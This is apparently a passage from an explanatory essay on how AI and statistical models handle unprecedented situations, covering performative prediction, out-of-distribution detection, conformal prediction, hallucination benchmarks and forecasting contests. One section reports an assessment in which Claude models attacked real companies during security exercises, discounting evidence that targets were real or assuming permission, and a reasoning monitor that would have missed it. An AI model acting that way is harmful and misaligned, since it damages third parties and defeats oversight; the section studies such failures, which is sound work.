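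Models trained on ordinary states predicted other ordinary states well, with errors of about 0.004 to 0.08. Under shocks of five standard deviations, the errors of the most flexible architectures, such as transformers, rose to between 3 and 4. Xu then trained the same architectures on the same number of examples, but drawn from a wider range of simulated shocks and policy rules. The table shows results for a simple economy in which government spending becomes higher and more persistent.

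| Model | Extreme shocks, ordinary training | Extreme shocks, wider training | New spending rule, ordinary training | New spending rule, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |

In some environments, changing the policy rule moved the economy into unfamiliar states, and the wider training cut errors there by a factor of 10 to 280. Where the new rule kept the economy close to familiar states, as when a central bank reacted more strongly to inflation, errors were already small and the wider training sometimes increased them.

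The large gains do not show that the networks learned to extrapolate, because the new policy rules in the test lay within the range of rules in the wider training data. The DSGE model had done the extrapolating, as the physical model SHiELD did for the climate emulator in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Xu also did not compare the theory-based examples with equally varied examples from another source, so the improvement may come from the variety of the data rather than the economics behind them.

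A more serious limit is that the same DSGE model produced both the training data and the correct answers. The test therefore cannot show what happens when the theory is wrong, and Xu warns that the generated data could then be "confidently wrong". A linear approximation to the same model had an error of about 0.8 under extreme shocks, roughly twice that of the simple neural network trained on ordinary states, which suggests that even small departures from the right theory matter. If real firms change their prices more often when inflation is high, a DSGE model with fixed price rigidity would generate misleading examples of the high-inflation states that the historical data lack.

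### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can change behaviour even if policy stays the same. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate, as when an app predicts a clear road and drivers crowd onto it. Forecasts about AI can also be performative if governments act on them.

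In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can exist. Suppose the outcome is a percentage that responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100.

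Forecasters still have to find that value. When the world changes, they usually retrain the model on the latest data. Suppose the mean outcome is 10 + e × forecast, where e measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. The forecaster starts at 0 and then uses each observed mean as the next forecast.

| Round | Forecast if e = 0.5 | Forecast if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
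| 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

A forecast f is self-consistent if f = 10 + ef, which gives f = 10/(1 − e). With e = 0.5, this value is 20, and each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. With e = 1.2, it is −50, and each round increases the forecast's distance from −50 by 20%. If the outcome could not exceed 100, the forecast would climb to 100 and stay there. It would then be perfectly accurate, but only because earlier forecasts had driven the outcome up.

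Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single point if ε < γ/β. For squared error in the example above, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. If the feedback is stronger or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, gives the same conditions.

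Some methods can handle stronger feedback. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), earlier algorithms could reach a stable random mixture of models, but only after deploying many different models. That may be practical for a website's recommendations, but a government cannot try dozens of economic policies until its forecasts stabilize.

#### Stable and optimal forecasts

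Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

These can differ, as in this version of their coin-toss example, with numbers chosen for illustration. Without any forecast, an event happens in 70% of cases of type A and 30% of cases of type B. A forecast moves the frequency by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecast for type A is 76.7%, since the frequency then becomes 70 + 0.25 × 26.7 = 76.7%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.179.

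But the optimal forecast is 90%. The event then happens in only 80% of cases, so the forecast is badly calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score, 0.170. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome less uncertain, which improves the score more than the poor calibration worsens it. The same is true of type B with a forecast of 10%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* how people already behave from *steering* their behavior, either of which can give a model a good score. When forecasts influence outcomes, a better score therefore doesn't always reflect better knowledge. They also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it, even if another model would do better once in use.

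#### Measuring the effect of a forecast

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows what happens when forecasters ignore this influence. Suppose e = 0.5 and a forecaster has always published 10, so the mean outcome has been 15. A new model trained on these outcomes predicts 15. If the forecaster then publishes 20, the mean outcome becomes 20, and the new model is off by 5. When the effect is linear, as it is here, changing the forecast increases the average squared error by e² times the average squared change in the forecast. This increase is zero only if forecasts have no influence or do not change.

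The effect e cannot be estimated from the old data. A mean of 15 under a constant forecast of 10 fits the rule 10 + 0.5 × forecast, but it also fits a mean of 15 whatever the forecast. If the forecaster had sometimes published 12 at random and recorded it, the mean outcome in those cases would have been 16. That increase of 1 for a forecast 2 higher would give e = 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such random variation makes the effect measurable when forecasts influence each person's outcome separately and do not change who is in the data. Forecasts in a few discrete categories can also help, under further assumptions.

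Including the forecast as an input can turn an apparent structural break into a covariate shift. Adding expected inflation did this in the Phillips-curve example, because the relation between output and unexpected inflation had not changed. But a response measured at forecasts of 10 and 12 may not hold at 40, and people may respond differently once they learn how the forecaster works.

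## Whether a model can tell that it is outside its experience

A wrong forecast does less damage if it comes with a warning, because the user can wait, ask someone else or leave a margin for error. Most of the failures described so far came without one. The climate emulators that wrongly cooled the land, for example, produced temperature maps that looked like any others. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* finds that models often extrapolate without notice to the user. Researchers have therefore tried to build *out-of-distribution detectors*, which flag inputs that are unlike the training data.

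### Distance, disagreement and confidence

The simplest detector measures how far a new input is from the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. In the materials experiments, this kind of measure was only loosely related to the error on a single case. One reason is that the distance doesn't depend on the pattern a model continues beyond the data. In the falling-ball example, x = 4 is equally far from the data for all four models, but if the ball is still falling, the quadratic fit has no error there and the kernel model is off by 16.

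False alarms are a problem for any detector when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cases and only 5% of familiar ones, and one case in a thousand is unfamiliar. Among 1,000 cases, it will flag about 50 familiar ones and one unfamiliar one, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

A second approach trains an *ensemble* of models from different random starting points or samples of the data, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. This works when models can fit the training data and still differ outside it. In Shen and Meinshausen's pollution experiment, the predictions of ordinary networks scattered widely as soon as the inputs left the training range. But models with the same inductive bias can agree on a wrong answer. A hundred regression trees trained on the falling ball would all predict about 4 at x = 4, so the ensemble would give no warning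 of the error.

Language models seem to have a similar problem. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. The models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024, and 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards, which came after or near the end of most of the models' training data. The rise was mostly among the four Claude models, which converged on similar cautious forecasts. The two periods contain different events, so the training cutoff may not be the only cause, but agreement between such models is weak evidence that their forecasts of the later events are right.

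A model's confidence can even rise as inputs become less familiar. Suppose a ReLU network sorts fruit into lemons and melons by width x, in units of 10 cm. It computes a score s = 2(x − 1) and converts it into a probability of "melon", 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The widest melon in training had x = 2 and gets 88%. A beach ball with x = 4 gets 99.8%, because the score keeps rising linearly with width. Low confidence is a more useful warning in the image classifiers that drift towards an average answer on unfamiliar inputs, but a user has to know which kind of network they have.

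### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Better engineering can improve these detectors only up to a point. Fang, Li and colleagues published proofs of these limits in 2022 and extended them in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, a detector trains only on labelled examples of known classes. It then receives a mixture of cases from known and new classes, in unknown proportions, and must name the class of each known case and mark the rest as new. Detection is *learnable* if, as training data accumulate, some algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule at a rate that holds for every combination of known and new classes under consideration.

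Their first theorem allows every possible combination. Detection is then not learnable if the detector has at least two ways of dividing inputs into known and new, because known and new classes can overlap. Suppose 20% of the known birds in a collection of photographs and half the birds of a new species are small and grey, and the detector can recognise all the others correctly.

| Share of cases from the new species | Error if small grey birds count as known | Error if they count as new |
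|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

The better rule depends on how common the new species is. The training photographs contain none of these birds, so they look the same whether the species is common or rare, no matter how many photographs there are.

The second theorem rules out overlap, but detection can still be unlearnable. It applies when three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one available rule marks it as new.
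- The rules have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that they can divide into known and new in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as known.

A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it is not enough for detecting new cases. Suppose a detector accepts any value between two thresholds as known, and half the known cases lie between 0 and 1 and half between 3 and 4. New cases make up half of the total. If they all lie at 2, the best rule accepts only one of the two known groups and has an error of 25%, while accepting everything from 0 to 4 has an error of 50%. If they all lie at 10, accepting everything from 0 to 4 has no error. The training data can't show which situation applies.

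Fang and colleagues also prove when detection can be learned. For fully connected neural networks, when known and new cases don't overlap, it can be learned exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of known cases, detection can be learned if and only if a single rule can come close to the best achievable result both on the known cases and on every kind of new case that might accompany them. They expect detection to be learnable for images when the new ones differ clearly from the known ones in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

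Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the theory is too pessimistic. They show that several of the negative results become positive under *non-uniform* learnability, which does not require one amount of data to be enough for every problem. This weaker standard doesn't help with the grey birds, because no amount of training data distinguishes the two situations.

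### Familiar inputs after a structural break

These theorems concern new classes of input. The detectors above cannot detect a structural break when the inputs stay familiar, because they do not use new outcomes. A bank's detector that flagged 2% of loan applicants before a change in bankruptcy law will still flag 2% afterwards, even if applicants with the same income and debts now default twice as often.

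The bank's data will show the change only gradually, as loan outcomes arrive. If the old default rate was 5% and the new one is 10%, a hundred completed loans will include about ten defaults instead of five. Ten or more would occur about 3% of the time under the old rate, so ten defaults would be fairly strong evidence of a change, but the bank may have made thousands of loans by then. A loan officer who had read about the new law, which was not among the model's inputs, could have suspected a problem on the first day.

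### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, surrounds a model's prediction with an interval that has a guaranteed chance of containing the outcome. The guarantee requires no assumption about how good the model is.

Suppose a forecaster wants intervals with 90% coverage and has 99 *calibration cases*, which the model did not see in training. The forecaster measures the size of the model's error on each and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 3 °C, each new interval is the prediction plus or minus 3 °C. A new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor model produces wide intervals, but they still have the stated coverage. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α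 + 1/(n + 1).

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but a structural break does not, because cases from the new regime always come last. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so intervals with 90% coverage overall could miss every time for a group that makes up 5% of cases.

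#### Reweighting under covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how a change in the inputs affects the reliability of prediction intervals. They repeatedly split 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections at random. Intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data, but 82.2% of the time on test data that favoured certain values of two of the inputs.

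Their remedy weights each calibration case by how common its inputs are in the new conditions relative to the old ones. This brought coverage back to 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves, but a user normally has to estimate them from a large set of new inputs.

In the earlier example, a hospital moves to a town of mostly old patients. If 10% of its 100 calibration patients are old, compared with 55% of patients in the new town, each old calibration patient gets a weight of 55/10 = 5.5 and each young one 45/90 = 0.5. The ten old patients then carry 55% of the total weight. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 100²/325, or about 31, so the interval is less reliable than one based on 100 patients from the new town.

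The method fails as overlap disappears. To be safe, it assumes the new patient's error could be infinite and gives that error a share of w(x)/(Σw + w(x)) in the ranking. If the new patient belongs to a group 12 times as common in the new town as in the old one, and the calibration weights still sum to 100, the share is 12/112, or 10.7%. Because this exceeds the permitted miss rate of 10%, the interval must be infinitely wide. If the old distribution contained no such patients, calculating the ratio would require division by zero and the guarantee would no longer apply. An infinite interval is at least a clear warning, but a user who estimates the weights may get a moderate number where the true ratio is infinite, and the interval will then look normal.

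*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) emphasises that reweighting also requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. If that relation changes but the distribution of inputs does not, every weight equals 1 and reweighting returns the old interval.

#### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the interval after each outcome according to the rule

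α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate the method uses to set the interval at step t, and γ is the size of the adjustment. The term err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it slightly.

They prove that, for any data, the observed miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ). If α₁ is also 0.1, this bound is 181/T, so the miss rate could be as high as about 28% over the first 1,000 forecasts and just under 12% over the first 10,000.

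In an invented example, the chance of an error larger than h before a structural break is 10^(−h), so an interval of ±1 misses 10% of the time. The break then makes every error 50% larger, so an interval of ±1.5 is needed to keep the miss rate at 10%. The table shows the average path of the adaptive rule, ignoring random variation, if all the calibration errors come from before the break.

| Forecasts since the break | Adaptive interval | Chance of a miss, adaptive | Chance of a miss, fixed at ±1 |
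|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.00 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 50 | ±1.12 | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| 100 | ±1.22 | 15.3% | 21.5% |
| 200 | ±1.37 | 12.1% | 21.5% |
| 400 | ±1.48 | 10.3% | 21.5% |

The adaptive interval is no better than the fixed one at the moment of change. The first 100 forecasts after the change contain about 18 misses instead of 10. If 1,000 forecasts with 100 misses came before them, the overall miss rate is still only 10.7%, so the failure barely shows in the long-run average. Recovery takes a few hundred outcomes, which means a couple of weeks for an hourly forecast and several decades for a quarterly one.

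A larger γ speeds up recovery but makes the intervals unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to below zero, which makes the next interval infinitely wide. Achieving the target average coverage also doesn't guarantee useful intervals, since a method could do so by alternating between infinite and empty ones in the right proportion.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock volatility. Fixed intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept close to 90% coverage. However, this figure is an average over 500 trading days. Coverage could still be 90% with 20 consecutive misses after a crash, if there were only 30 misses in the other 480 days. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) confirms that for large, sudden and unknown shifts, the available guarantee is the weaker one,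 which applies to average coverage.

### How often language models guess

A language model can also give a warning in words by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark of this ability called AA-Omniscience, which began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined.

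The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
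| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

Knowing more facts does not make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model when it came out, but it has the highest rate in this table. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported earlier that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly but had rates of 64% and 81%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, ten points more than Argon, but its rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. Carbon therefore answered about 5% of all questions wrongly, up from about 2% for Argon.

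Rates can also fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-6 Astra's rate changed little, from 51% to 50%.

Scoring incentives are one likely reason models guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing beats declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Artificial Analysis argues that scoring without a penalty encourages models and the companies that train them to attempt every question.

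A low rate on this benchmark is useful evidence about factual questions, but it may not carry over to situations without precedent. The benchmark's questions have known answers, and the model has to detect when it lacks one. After a structural break, the model may have learned the old relation thoroughly and fail to detect that anything is missing. The benchmark cannot test this case because nobody can mark a forecast about an unprecedented event as a guess until the outcome is known.

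### When a model discounts the evidence

A model sometimes reaches the wrong conclusion even when its inputs contain signs that the situation is unfamiliar. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

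One model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to fresh copies of that model, one at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the exercise it interpreted that evidence in a way that favoured continuing. A second model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued.

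Given the instructions, it was reasonable to start with a strong belief in the simulation. Suppose the initial odds were 99 to 1 in its favour, and each observation was three times as likely in a real system as in a simulation. After ten independent observations, the odds should be about 600 to 1 in favour of a real system (3¹⁰/99). A model that explains away each observation separately would stay at 99 to 1 for the simulation.

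Failure to recognise the situation was only part of the problem. A third model identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic edited the first model's transcript to make the real surroundings more obvious, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An alarm that made the model less certain might therefore not have changed its actions.

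In July the company said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the explanation relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. One of the company's newer monitoring systems reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. It would also have missed the first model's incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

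## How well language models judge unfamiliar questions

Some critics think nobody should rely on a language model's judgement in a new situation, because of how the model learned. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns only from data about the past.
2. A situation without precedent does not appear in that data.
3. The model therefore has no warrant for its judgements about that situation.

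*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as "always backward looking" and contrasts it with human "counter-to-data" reasoning, in which people set aside evidence that seems conclusive, form a theory of why it may be wrong, and run experiments to get new evidence. Its main example is Airbnb. Investors and hotel experts saw no sign that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. The founders reasoned that travellers would do so if a website could match them with hosts and build trust between them, for example through ratings, and tested the idea by building the site.

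The column's example is a company that had already succeeded when it was chosen. Many founders of failed companies also ignored the evidence against them, and a fair test would count them too. Bonelli's study of venture capital, which the column cites, is better support. In it, investors who used data-driven tools backed start-ups that resembled earlier ones, and the start-ups they backed were less likely to become major successes. But the study dates from 2023, so it provides little evidence about current language models.

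### What training on the past rules out

The first premise is roughly true of a model's training, but people also learn only from the past. If the argument worked, no human expert would be justified in judging a new situation either, since Hume's problem of induction applies to every learner. The column avoids this result by claiming that people can also reason causally about cases they have not seen and run experiments that produce new data. Whether AI systems can do these things too has to be tested, since it doesn't follow from how they learn.

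The column's tests are out of date. They include word puzzles, letter sequences in a scrambled alphabet, and ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. When the column appeared, people did far better on ARC than any AI system, including OpenAI's o3 model of December 2024. A later version of ARC puts the player in unfamiliar game environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version with standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

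Mathematics offers even clearer evidence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training data contained a proof, so a model that learns from the past can still find answers that people don't already have.

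Less famous problems give a better idea of how often this works. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. A system built on GPT-6 Astra solved nine, and the model alone solved seven. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made major errors on all ten.

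These results also show that the second premise is ambiguous. The proof of a new theorem is absent from the training data, but it combines familiar parts using rules of logic that are the same for every theorem. The shortest-route network succeeded with this kind of novelty on larger maps. Forecasting an economy under new rules is different because it has no equivalent to the fixed rules of logic.

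### Why quick checks matter

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew that doubt in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), partly because models had solved important open problems in mathematics. By then he was working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. The mathematical results do answer his original doubt, but success at proofs may not carry over to forecasts, because people can check a proof much sooner.

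A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and keep one that works. Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, and the checker finds it. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the 50 answers at random has a 10% chance of being right. Thirty experts needed two days to grade the First Proof solutions, but it can take years to learn whether a policy or a research programme was a good choice.

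Models can show good judgement on new problems when feedback is quick. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight machine-learning problems with no published solutions. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system did the programming. Human experts had the same programming system and budget of 40 hours on one specialised processor, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Even so, the result contradicts the claim in the Communications of the ACM column that reasoning against the data and experimenting "cannot be automated".

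Models did much worse at judging research that nobody had carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by an earlier Claude model. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

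Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the others scored near chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). The two models other than GPT-6.2 Astra scored near chance. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to luck, but the gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain that way.

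Part of that gap arose because, as Baig and colleagues found, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they addressed the same one. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

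The experts' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Nobody ran the proposed studies, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the research communities but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, rated the proposals below the human papers, and the gap was widest on expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This supports the sceptics better than the Airbnb story does, because it suggests that the models' departures from human consensus were mostly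 weak ideas. But the reviewers were judging expected success, and they may have underrated unusual ideas just as investors underrated Airbnb.

### The forecasting record

Forecasting contests have a firmer standard, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from data series such as interest rates and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute, which runs the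 benchmark, considered this significant because market questions often require judgement about "novel, one-off events".

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, though research has found that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are very novel. They include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

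The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. The score is 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The bots scored −20, which means they typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%.

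| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This does not prove that they are equal. For spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest advantage. In summer, human professionals still took the top four individual places.

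#### Copying the market

A forecaster can do well on market questions by repeating the market's price, which ForecastBench shows to entrants. Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores about 0.02 better than the market's. That difference would be significant if they were the only two entrants tested. Other people had singled out both before Dominus's analysis, so their lead is some evidence that they added information of their own.

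Most of the simpler systems' accuracy came from the market price. ForecastBench reports scores as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

Stronger models can forecast about as well as prediction markets without seeing the market price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date, and the researchers blocked prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions with a matching market, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below it. The models were still far from certain about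 most events. Across all 287 questions, the best model's squared error was only 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always said 50%.

Matching the market is also less useful when the market may be wrong. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* found that an AI system did as well as the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment contrasts this with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders concluded that the Fed would stop raising rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. This is a single case, chosen by a company with an interest in the result, but it shows how a system that follows the market can fail during a shock.

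### What the contest questions leave out

Most of the questions behind these records resolve quickly. In Wang and colleagues' test, the median time between forecast and deadline was 62 days, and the longest was 184. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus' spring contest covered events between January and May. ForecastBench also includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with short horizons or based on data series. A ten-year forecast made in 2026 cannot be scored until 2036, when few people will still be using the model that made it.

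Many of the questions also recur, such as those about company earnings and official statistics. Even one-off events usually belong to a familiar class. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which an AI system recently came third. One of the contest's questions is who will win an election in Nepal. That election has never happened before, but forecasters can learn from many others. Dominus found that half the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled.

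A short contest will also probably miss a structural break. If a break large enough to make most forecasts wrong occurs about once in ten years, a four-month contest has roughly a 3% chance of including one. A good record over several such contests is therefore mainly evidence about forecasting while existing patterns hold.

#### First-of-a-kind events

None of these contests reports a separate score for events without precedent. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' analysis of the models' failures. On 76 of their 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than if they had always answered 50%, both with and without search. Sometimes the public consensus was wrong. For one film, every published forecast of its opening takings was too high, and search returned only those forecasts. Models treated the few dissenting forecasts they found as remote possibilities.

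This is what the sceptics would expect, but the forecaster's dilemma applies here as it did to record weather, because choosing cases by their outcome makes even a well-calibrated forecaster look bad. A fair test would label questions as unprecedented before they resolve and then compare models with people on them. No published benchmark seems to do this, so nobody knows whether novelty reduces models' accuracy more than people's. One hint is that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

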